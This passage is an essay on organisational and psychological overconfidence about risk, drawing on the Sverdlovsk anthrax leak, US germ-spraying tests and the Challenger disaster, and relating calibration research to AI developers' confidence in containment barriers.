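Secrecy made outside checks on safety almost impossible. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, published by the US National Defense University, describes a program with a higher classification than nuclear weapons, because a treaty was about to make it illegal. Even within the Soviet General Staff, probably only a few people knew about it. The leadership around Brezhnev left weapons decisions to the military, with what one Soviet analyst called "essentially no political oversight". In 1979 Yeltsin, the most powerful civilian in the region, demanded entry to Compound 19, and according to a military official who spoke to Alibek, the defence minister had him turned away. An inspector could at least have asked why there was no second barrier, but might not have caught the missing filter, since inspectors who visited Dugway missed its live anthrax for years.

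The program also had no reliable way to pass lessons from one site to another. It sent Chernyshov to Stepnogorsk, a new anthrax plant in Kazakhstan that Alibek directed, but nobody in authority told Alibek about Chernyshov's part in the accident. Staff exchanged rumours, and Alibek says he applied what he had learned from Sverdlovsk. The ground around the Stepnogorsk plant was bare, partly because of the belief that hosing down bushes at Sverdlovsk had spread the anthrax. If Meselson and colleagues are right, that lesson was mostly mistaken. The US Army kept its 1970 report on the Dugway sheep confidential for eight years, so Alibek was too generous in thinking that a Western government would have investigated an accident like Sverdlovsk thoroughly and circulated the findings.

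Some staff kept accidents to themselves. In the year after the leak, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Kozhevnikov was escorting containers of dried anthrax across Compound 19 when a cart hit a bump and one container fell open. He closed it, ordered disinfectant and did not tell his superiors. In March 1983, Alibek stepped into a puddle of liquid tularemia culture at another plant. He reported a small spill to the local KGB officer, as the rules required. By the next day, officials in Moscow had heard that the whole region was in danger, and an angry general was soon on his way. When Alibek developed a fever, he told the general it was a cold. He then got antibiotics privately through a friend's wife, because he expected his superiors to accuse him of hiding how serious the accident was.

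This is among the more believable parts of the memoir, because Alibek was there and the story embarrasses him. He hid the accident mainly because he feared blame, which also keeps people in open laboratories from reporting accidents. Secrecy made the accident easier to hide. Alibek remarks that in the United States he could not have obtained such a large dose without a good explanation.

The false public record misled the Soviet government as well as foreigners. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) published internal papers from the last years of the cover-up. In December 1989 officials decided to keep saying that the outbreak had natural causes. The next month the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the accident was under investigation. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that there had been no accident, and that exchanging information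 with the Americans would contradict earlier Soviet statements. The Foreign Ministry withdrew its wording the following day. In May 1990 the Politburo member for military industry sent Gorbachev a selective account of the program. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another and to their president. Anyone who judged the program's safety from the official record would not have learned of the leak at Sverdlovsk.

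American deception also helped the Soviet program. In the late 1960s the US government spread false hints that it had a clandestine biological weapons program. The historians Leitenberg and Zilinskas consider this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. It may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their program. Soviet weapons scientists later told the two historians that the KGB had told them this in mandatory briefings.

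### Spraying San Francisco

The US military also tested biological warfare methods over its own cities without telling the residents. For seven days in September 1950, a Navy ship sprayed two kinds of bacteria, which the planners believed were harmless, off San Francisco to learn whether an enemy could attack a port from the sea. According to Today in History's *January 14, 1967 The Cloud*, measurements at 43 stations implied that each of the city's 800,000 residents had inhaled at least 5,000 particles. The Army's report concluded that such an attack was feasible and, according to Priceonomics, did not address the residents' safety.

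Edward Nevin, a 75-year-old retired pipe fitter, was in a San Francisco hospital recovering from prostate surgery. Two days after the spraying ended, he developed an infection with *Serratia marcescens*, one of the two bacteria. It spread to his heart and killed him. Ten other patients had similar infections, and the hospital had no earlier record of the bacterium.

Most of the public learned about the tests only in the late 1970s. The U.S. Senate's *Biological Testing Involving Human Subjects by the Department of Defense, 1977* (1977) records hearings that March and May on "serious deficiencies" in how the department protected human subjects. The Army disclosed that it had carried out 239 secret open-air germ warfare tests. Nevin's descendants then sued the government for $11 million.

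The government argued that volunteers had not become infected after inhaling 160 million of the bacteria, far more than anyone in the city could have inhaled. Live *Serratia* usually turns red, but cultures from the San Francisco samples had not, so the bacteria might also have been dead. The family lost, partly because the law protects the government from lawsuits over some policy decisions.

It is still unclear whether the spraying killed Nevin. The timing and the hospital's earlier record support the family's claim. But all eleven patients were in one hospital, and a cloud over the whole city should have caused infections in other hospitals too. The experiment with volunteers is weak evidence about an old man who had just had surgery. Nobody seems to have kept the patients' bacteria to compare with the Navy's.

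Secrecy is probably one reason the question cannot be settled. Nevin's doctors did not know the Navy had just sprayed this microbe over the city. If they had known, they could have saved samples and asked other hospitals to look for cases. The planners had assumed the bacteria were harmless and kept the test secret from the people most likely to notice any harm.

### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy about dangerous pathogens is justified because details of how a program grew or spread them could help an attacker. The U.S. Army (2009) removed parts of its 1977 history of the American program before releasing it to a member of the public.

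Secret programs also produced much of modern biosafety practice. Arnold Wedum's group at Fort Detrick had advantages that few hospitals or universities could match, including a large budget, hundreds of infections to study and regular blood tests of its staff. In 1955 the group hosted a safety conference for people from three American weapons sites, all of whom needed security clearance. The meetings added unclassified sessions in 1957 and admitted other federal agencies and universities in the 1960s. They later grew into the main American professional association for biosafety.

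This history supports secrecy about weapons more than about safety. Detrick's safety research began in secret, and other laboratories could use it only after Wedum and his colleagues shared it. Much of it was also safe to share. For example, a warning that pipetting throws microbes into the air protects laboratory workers but is of little use to an attacker.

The doctors at Sverdlovsk needed to know that anthrax had escaped, when it escaped and which way the wind had been blowing. This information would not have helped anyone build a weapon, but it would have exposed a breach of the treaty. Alibek adds that officials feared panic. That is a more respectable motive, but they had already accepted some risk of panic by warning the public about anthrax in meat.

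### What the archives cannot show

In December 1990, the Soviet Council of Ministers reportedly ordered the remaining documents on the outbreak destroyed. Some evidence survived, including the pathologists' notes. Other gaps in the record are harder to fill. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners at length about strategy, but the two volumes of results never mention biological weapons. Russia's military biological institutes remain closed to outsiders. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the government went back to denying that the country had ever had an offensive program after Vladimir Putin came to power.

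The field study established where the spores came from and, almost certainly, the day they escaped, but not which equipment failed or how much was released. Those answers, and any record of how far the managers trusted their filters before April 1979, would have to come from the plant's files, if anyone kept them.

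## Experiments on overconfidence and the illusion of control

Archives seldom record how sure a weapons scientist was before an accident. Psychologists can measure confidence directly by asking people how sure they are before showing them the answer. But most of their volunteers were students or online workers who had never handled anything dangerous, so the experiments are better evidence of the mistakes people tend to make than of how often developers make them.

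### Ranges that are too narrow

In one common test, volunteers answer questions such as "How long is the Nile?" with a range, chosen so that there is a 1% chance the truth is below it and a 1% chance the truth is above it. Over many questions, the truth should fall outside 2% of the ranges. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, it fell outside 20% to 50% of them.

Suppose she answers 50 such questions. For the length of the Nile she says 5,000 to 6,000 kilometres, which is a miss because the river is about 6,650 kilometres long. If she misses 17 of the 50, her miss rate is 34%, when she expected to miss only one in 50. Someone whose ranges really had a 98% chance of containing the truth would miss four or more out of 50 less than 2% of the time, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for 17 misses.

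A participant asked to estimate distances as ranges could avoid being wrong by answering "1 to 40,000 kilometres" every time, so a useful score also has to reward narrow ranges. Similarly, a developer who says only that the risk of losing control is "not zero" can never be wrong.

In the best-known experiment of this type, in 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested Harvard business students who had studied the basics of decision analysis. One group gave ranges meant to have a 98% chance of containing the right answer, but the answer fell outside them 46% of the time. Another gave 99.8% ranges, which should miss once in 500 questions, and missed 40% of the time. A third gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible and missed 47% of the time. The students seem to have given much the same range whatever level of certainty the researchers asked for. If developers do the same, a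 "one in a million" estimate based on judgement alone may mean little more than "very unlikely".

People were still overconfident when they were shown the relevant history. In a 1973 experiment, 31 people saw years of past figures for quantities such as the consumer price index before making forecasts. 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the lowest and highest past figures as their range.

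Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that answers people gave with complete certainty were wrong about 20% of the time. Volunteers became better calibrated when they had to write down reasons their answer might be wrong.

Laboratory figures probably overstate everyday overconfidence, because researchers may pick unusually tricky questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Overconfidence shrinks when researchers draw questions at random from a subject people know well. But this is less reassuring for someone developing a new weapon or AI model, who has to answer unfamiliar questions.

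### Langer's lottery tickets

The illusion of control is the overestimation of one's influence over an outcome, including one set by chance. The American psychologist Ellen Langer named it in 1975, in a paper that reported six experiments. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the most famous one, in which she sold office workers $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. She let 27 people choose their ticket and assigned tickets to 26 others. Shortly before the draw, she offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96.

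In another of Langer's experiments, some people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket over several days, and others learned them all at once. She then offered to exchange each ticket for one in a lottery with clearly better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept the worse ticket, compared with 32% of the others. If this was an illusion of control, it led people to give up a better chance of winning.

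People who ask a high price for a lottery ticket may not expect it to win. They may want more money for a ticket with a favourite player on it, or may dread watching a ticket they sold win the prize. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, therefore asked people directly about their chances, and in some experiments let them bet money. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and registered their plans in advance. In the first nine, which used lotteries and chocolates, people who chose for themselves expected no better result than people who had no choice. In a later experiment, people with a choice bet more when choosing actually improved their odds, so the bets could detect a real difference.

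The researchers did find a small effect when they hid a prize in one of several boxes. With three boxes, people who had chosen their box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, and people without a choice gave theirs 32.1%. But 76% of all participants in that experiment rated their box no better or worse than chance. Most of the rest seem to have believed from the start that some boxes were luckier, and those who could choose picked those boxes. Clark and Wohl reply that this is close to what Langer meant, since lottery players pick family birthdays because they already think those numbers are special. Their reply is a fair defence of the idea that people see skill in games of chance, but it doesn't support the claim that choosing creates the belief.

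*The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a blog post, quotes a 1995 paper in which Anton Kühberger and three colleagues also failed to reproduce Langer's results or related ones in any of four experiments.

A companion study has held up better in replications. Langer and Jane Roth had people predict coin tosses and arranged for some of them to be right mostly at the beginning. Those people later rated themselves as better at predicting than the others did. Eben, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, repeated the study online with 289 people and found the same effect, though it was smaller. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this replication as a success and a second one as mixed. The effect of early luck is the part of this research most relevant to weapons laboratories, because managers whose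 laboratory gets through its first years without a death may credit their own skill. Nobody has run the experiment on laboratory managers, however.

*Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013) reports an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations across the literature, so about 73% of people in conditions designed to create the illusion would score above the average person in the comparison group. This average is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to publish successful experiments than failed ones. The experiments also measured such different things that they may not all concern the same illusion. Given the large experiments of 2021, Langer's lottery-ticket experiment is weak evidence that developers overestimate their control.

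### Three meanings of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish three errors that researchers have called "overconfidence." Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high compared with others. Overprecision is being too sure that one's answer is right, for example by giving too narrow a range for an estimate. A laboratory could be right that it is the safest in the country and still overestimate how safe it is.

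Moore and Healy gave 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question quizzes. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, participants estimated their own score and another person's.

| Quiz | Average score | Average score people thought they had |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 |

People overestimated their performance on the hard quizzes and slightly underestimated it on the easy ones. But they wrongly thought that others had done better than they had on the hard quizzes and worse on the easy ones.

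Moore and Healy's explanation does not require vanity. People have only a rough impression of how they did, so they combine it with what they expected beforehand. If w is the weight a person gives to the expectation, then:

estimate = w × expected score + (1 − w) × impression

Suppose someone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, and her impression of her score after taking it is accurate on average. She estimates her score by giving her expectation a weight of 0.2 and her impression a weight of 0.8. If she scored 1, her average estimate will be 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, which is too high. If she scored 9, it will be 8.2, which is too low. She knows less about how other people did, so her estimates of their scores stay closer to 5. She therefore ranks herself too low after a hard quiz and too high after an easy one.

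This theory does not explain overprecision, which appears more consistently than the other errors. It also gives little reason to treat overestimation as a fixed trait. Li (2024) compared people's results on baseball forecasts, reasoning puzzles and guesses of weight, and found that those who overestimated themselves on one task did not reliably do so on another. An employer therefore could not use a trivia quiz to identify the engineers who will trust a faulty barrier.

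### When people have more control than they think

By the same reasoning, people with almost no control should overestimate it, and people with a great deal should underestimate it. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore tested this in 2011 by asking people how much their mouse clicks controlled the colour of a screen. Collins summarises the results in another blog post, *The illusion of the illusion of control*. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time, and judged it correctly at 100%.

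These results call for some caution because Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Moore states on *Keeping The Illusion Of Control Under Control*, the Many Co-Authors page about the source of the paper's data, that Gino handled all the data files. He also reports that he and others have since directly repeated one of the three studies and largely confirmed its results. The finding that people underestimate high levels of control does not depend on Gino's data, because Moore and Healy cite work from 1965 and 1979 that had already found it.

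The strongest evidence against a general illusion of control is that Langer studied games of pure chance. Players have no control over these games, so they cannot underestimate it, and any error they make would look like an illusion of control. A psychologist who tested only people with near-total control would find that they underestimate it.

The experiments therefore predict that people will overestimate their control mainly when they have little of it. That prediction could fit the open-air spraying of VX near Dugway, where much of the outcome depended on the wind, better than it fits a modern laboratory with good safety cabinets and vaccines. Some careful laboratories may well be safer than their staff believe.

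But a developer who claims near-total control can hardly be underestimating it, because actual control can be only slightly greater than claimed but could be much less. Similarly, the near-zero risk estimates in *Probing the Improbable* could be far too low but only slightly too high. A developer who underestimated a high degree of control would admit to more risk than there is.

### Experts in their own field

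Experts make the same kinds of errors, though often smaller ones. Physicists publish an error bar with each measurement, and later measurements are usually precise enough to check it. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with a stated error of 4. The modern value is about 299,792, which differs from his by four times his stated error.

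In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked many measurements in physics. They counted how often a new result differed from an old one by more than 2.3 times the old standard deviation, which should happen about 2% of the time. It happened for about 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties, and for 7% to 57% of the measurements in smaller sets. The physicists did much better than most students, but large differences were still more common than their error bars implied. Error bars mostly reflect the variation a scientist can see between readings, so they tend to leave out unnoticed flaws in the instrument. An estimate of how well a dangerous system is contained can likewise leave out flaws that its developers haven't noticed.

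In the 1970s Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers how high workers could build an embankment before the clay under it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged those chances correctly and their errors had been independent, the probability of all seven ranges missing would have been 1 in 128. But they were all judging the same embankment and had presumably learned similar methods, so they may have made one shared mistake rather than seven separate ones.

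Weather forecasters are the main exception. In one study, they gave ranges for the next day's temperature that should have missed 25% of the time and actually missed 21% of the time. Experts can therefore be well calibrated, at least when they forecast the next day's weather.

### A stake in the answer

Most of these volunteers had no reason to prefer one answer to another, but a developer usually does, because a system judged safe can go ahead and one judged dangerous may have to stop. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested how having a stake in the outcome affects the way people read evidence. They gave pairs of students the papers from a real injury lawsuit and asked them to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. The students also predicted what a judge had awarded and earned a bonus for being close.

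Some students learned which side they were on before they read the papers, and others learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same stake when they negotiated, but only the first group had it while reading. In the first group, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% in the second, and the two sides' predictions were much farther apart. The bonus gave everyone a reason to be accurate, so the students were probably not just bluffing. They seem to have noticed and believed the evidence that favoured them.

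An engineer who reads test results for her own barrier is like a student who already knows her side. A rival or campaigner who wants the barrier to fail is too, to some extent. The experiment supports having someone with no stake read the results first. It is weaker evidence of how large the bias would be among professionals, who may have a reputation for accuracy to protect and could be killed by their own mistakes.

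The consequences of a mistake can also make forecasters more cautious. In 1951 eight forecasters in Salt Lake City attached probabilities to 1,095 forecasts of rain or snow, and most of the probabilities were too high. The forecasters may have been sensibly hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet. A weapons program had less reason to exaggerate danger, because a false alarm could delay its work and an underestimate might go unnoticed for years.

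### Fast answers and rare disasters

American weather forecasters had improved a great deal by the late 1960s. In forecasts that the Weather Bureau collected from across the country in 1967 and 1968, the stated chance of rain or snow in the nearest forecast period differed from how often it fell by only three percentage points on average. Allan Murphy, who studied forecasters for decades, attributed the improvement to their growing experience with probabilities. Forecasters also faced much the same question every day and learned the answer soon afterwards.

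Prompt feedback alone does not guarantee improvement. One expert predicted attendance at two local cinemas for more than a year and saw the results throughout. Actual attendance fell inside the expert's 50% ranges only 37% of the time, and nearly all the improvement came in the first few days. Alpert and Raiffa gave some of their students a detailed report on their mistakes and urged them to widen their ranges. Misses in two groups fell from 39% to 23%, which was still more than ten times the rate the students' ranges implied.

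Developers of dangerous systems may never see the disaster whose odds they are estimating, which makes their estimates harder to check. In an early simulation, a badly calibrated person who said 20% when she should have said 35%, and 80% when she should have said 70%, still had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a test of 100 questions. No developer has 100 disasters to learn from, though near misses could provide some of the missing feedback.

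Forecasts of rare failures are also hard to score because the failures may share a cause. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argued in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a forecaster who gets no feedback between forecasts should expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. Suppose a manager gives each of ten laboratories a 90% chance of a year without a leak, and all ten use the same type of filter. If that type is faulty, all ten may leak, and one mistake will have made ten forecasts wrong. If none of them leaks, all ten results could likewise be due to the filter. Kadane and Lichtenstein doubted that this problem explained away the overconfidence found in earlier experiments, but they thought efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

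### From volunteers to AI developers

An outsider cannot take an error rate from any of these experiments and apply it to a developer. Students' 98% ranges failed 30% of the time, but a laboratory's 98% assurances may fail at a different rate. Weapons scientists had years of training and colleagues who could correct them, and many faced the danger themselves. They also worked under secrecy, rank and deadlines, which a quiz does not reproduce. These differences could make their judgement better or worse. The experiments do show that honest, intelligent people can be badly overconfident.

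There is little evidence on overconfidence among people who work with AI. In early 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, studied 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks, deciding at random for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with them. The tools have improved much since, but the study is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge their own performance on familiar work. It does not measure how well they judge a safety barrier.

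AI specialists have also sometimes underestimated AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave roughly a 9% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. One question is not enough to tell whether they were badly calibrated. But developers who underestimate what their next model can do may also overestimate how well barriers designed for a weaker model will work on it.

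Nobody seems to have published a study that compares AI developers' stated confidence in their own barriers with how often those barriers held. Such a study would be easier for AI than it was for anthrax, because developers could run hundreds of tests of a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from other systems, in the time a weapons laboratory needed for one test. Before each test, they could record how likely they thought the sandbox was to hold. The results would still provide little evidence about a model much more capable than those tested.

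## Why organisations misjudge their own risks

Managers, deadlines and rules all shape an organisation's official estimate of a risk, so the organisation can be badly overconfident even if its engineers are well calibrated. The best-documented case is NASA, the American space agency, before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

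The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

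NASA flew the shuttles 135 times before retiring them in 2011, and lost two, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. The chance of losing two or more in 135 flights is about 39% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The engineers were roughly right, while the managers, who spoke for the organisation, underestimated the risk by a factor of a thousand or more.

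### Bad news on its way up

A risk estimate can shrink a thousandfold without anyone lying. If three levels of management each report a tenth of the risk they are told about, 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 100,000. One supervisor might leave out a worry because a fix is on the way, and the next might drop the word "probably". This is only an illustration, since Feynman did not trace NASA's figure through each level of management.

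He did collect several estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |

Rank explains only part of this. The Marshall engineers reported to the managers, whose estimate of the risk was over 300 times lower. But Rocketdyne's engineers, who were closest to the hardware, were far more optimistic than Marshall's. They may have known the engine better, or they may have trusted it more because their company had built it. The flight record doesn't show which, because no shuttle was lost to a main engine failure, and there was about a 26% chance of losing none even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight.

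Contractors have a further reason to keep quiet, because their firm can lose its main customer if they report bad news, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Weapons programs had the same problem within a single chain of command. At Dugway's anthrax laboratory, for example, managers played down mishaps in their reports to headquarters.

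NASA's managers also had evidence that did not depend on their engineers. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

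### Deadlines and the burden of proof

On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three places held a conference call about the weather, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to −5.5°C overnight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold could endanger the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. Thiokol first advised against launching. After NASA managers challenged this advice, Thiokol's managers discussed it privately and withdrew it. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) reports that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe.

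The weak data about cold seals would have stopped the launch if someone had been required to show that it was safe, but allowed it under a rule of flying unless someone showed that it was dangerous. A launch date pushes an organisation towards the second rule, because the consequences of a delay are easy to see and the people who want to delay have to justify it.

Feynman described how officials gradually altered written standards, usually with arguments that sounded logical, because engineering often could not keep pace with the launch schedule under the original criteria. His most detailed example is the turbine blades in one of the engine's fuel pumps. NASA had originally followed a practice of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator. Before engineers certified an engine for a given running time, two sample engines had to run for twice that long without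 failing, and the FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure.

Then blades began to crack, in one case after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit. When someone objected that this removed the twofold safety margin, officials pointed to a turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, since half of that, 1,900 seconds, was still above the limit. But two other turbines that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. And the cracks found at 1,375 seconds could have formed at any time after 1,100 seconds, when inspectors had last seen those blades intact. Finally, officials proposed to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, a definition under which no engine had ever failed.

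Feynman conceded that the last argument might be correct, since three engines had run for a long time with a few cracked blades and no blade had broken off. But he objected that nobody understood the cracks well enough to be sure. Each change to the rule was defensible, but together they eliminated a twofold safety margin.

NASA had similar trouble seventeen years later. Before the *Columbia* accident, management said that safety came first, but NASA also gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station. Dulac and colleagues argue that the screensaver contradicted management's message.

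### Warnings that came to nothing

On several earlier flights, hot gas had eaten into the shuttle's rubber O-rings or blown past them, which the designers had never intended. According to Hond, engineers added a heat-resistant putty and made repeated fixes. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk.

After one earlier flight, the erosion went a third of the way through the radius of an O-ring. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman thought this misused the term. If engineers design a bridge to carry a certain load and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Similarly, the O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. Officials also had a formula for predicting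 the erosion, but some of the measurements behind it were twice the predicted value and others were half.

The shuttle program had completed 24 flights safely before *Challenger*'s last. At the engineers' estimated risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79%, so that record gave hardly any reason to prefer the managers' lower estimate. The O-ring erosion was much better evidence, and it supported the engineers' estimate.

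The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about nine years studying why NASA misread the warning signs before the Challenger launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) argues that the launch was a mistake made by people who were mostly following their organisation's own procedures. She rejects press accounts that managers knew the danger and overrode the engineers to keep to the schedule. In what she called the normalisation of deviance, an organisation comes to accept warning signs because earlier ones led to no disaster. A seal shows damage, engineers analyse it and declare it tolerable, the next flight succeeds, and that amount of damage becomes the new normal. The next, slightly worse result then seems close to past experience, even though it is far from what the design specified. Knowledge was also scattered among separate groups that tended to keep it to themselves, so few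 people saw the whole trend.

Feynman was less sure that the managers were honest. He suggested that either NASA wanted to protect its funding by assuring the government of its perfection, or its managers sincerely believed the 1 in 100,000 figure and were barely in touch with their own engineers. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, he said in 1986 that NASA had either deliberately misled Congress and the public or lacked common sense.

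The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Vaughan explains how people in well-documented engineering reviews came to accept damaged seals. Feynman doubted a number that NASA gave to outsiders. The claim that the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" comes from a 1985 safety analysis for missions that would carry plutonium, where a frank figure might have made approval harder to get. The launch decision was therefore probably an honest misjudgement, while the published odds may have been partly meant to persuade.

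In NASA's work on the shuttle's flight software, Feynman saw no sign of the gradual self-deception he had found elsewhere in the agency. A separate group checked the software as a suspicious customer would, and NASA treated any error the group found as serious, even though it had harmed nobody. The group had found only about six unexpected errors in the whole history of the program. However, managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because the record was so good.

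### Barriers that fail together

Suppose a developer has three barriers, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million. Now add a shared cause, such as a power cut or a badly trained crew, that disables all three 1 time in 1,000. The probability that all three fail becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

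which is about a thousand times higher. Nearly all the risk now comes from the shared cause, so improving the barriers hardly helps. If each failed only 1 time in 1,000 by itself, the developer could announce odds of 1 in a billion, and the true figure would still be about 1 in 1,000. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would not help either.

Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal this. Each would fail about 1.1 times in 100 instead of once, a difference that would take tens of thousands of trials to notice. An organisation that gives each barrier to a different team is more likely to make this kind of mistake, because every team can be right about its own barrier while nobody studies what the barriers share.

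Each joint in *Challenger*'s boosters had two O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the first ring's failure caused the second to fail, and that the backup made the launch decision worse by convincing officials that the shuttle would survive a cold launch even if the first ring failed. In the 1980s an airliner out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the O-rings off the new oil plugs in each. Having three engines is good protection against a random fault, but not against the same maintenance error in all of them.

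A safety device can cause an accident. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that extra security guards can make a nuclear site less secure in three ways. The guards may share a flaw, each may leave the work to the others, and managers may take bigger risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, makes the fair objection that this shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding more might still bring a substantial benefit. Leveson and colleagues prefer to remove the hazard or simplify the system, which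 they say is usually cheaper and more effective than adding backups.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Better management could in principle correct all of these faults, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that in some systems it would not be enough. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia entry on the theory, starts from the fact that every part of a system can fail, including its operators and safety devices. What happens next depends on how complex and how tightly coupled the system is. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, each failure spreads quickly to other parts and leaves no time to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a missing teacher does little harm. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and when it fails the reason is usually plain. A nuclear power plant is both complex and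 tightly coupled. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they are built into such a system, even if they are rare.

Perrow's model case was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of a reactor's core melted in 1979. Four failures together caused the accident, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Perrow concluded that society should redesign, shrink or abandon such systems if they could kill hundreds of people at once.

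Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers and American air traffic control, which they called high-reliability organisations because they run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. Their leaders put safety first, and the organisations train constantly, learn from near misses and duplicate important checks. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck can call off a landing. According to a passage from Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), the theorists think a well-designed organisation can make up for people's weaknesses, including their imperfect rationality.

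Leveson and colleagues doubt that these examples answer Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. The carriers were operating in peacetime when the researchers visited, so they could postpone flights when the weather was bad. Both used technology that changed slowly and staff understood almost completely. Safety was also nearly the whole purpose of the work, whereas most organisations exist to produce something else.

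They also criticise both theories for assuming that accidents begin with a failure. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part had worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief, normal signal as they unfolded, and the software registered this as contact with the ground and shut the engines down too early. Backup parts would not have prevented the crash, since they only help when a part fails.

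### Sagan's test

Nuclear weapons were the case most likely to prove the optimists right, because the American commands in charge of them had money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Sagan searched formerly classified archives for close calls, and several of those he found date from a single week of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

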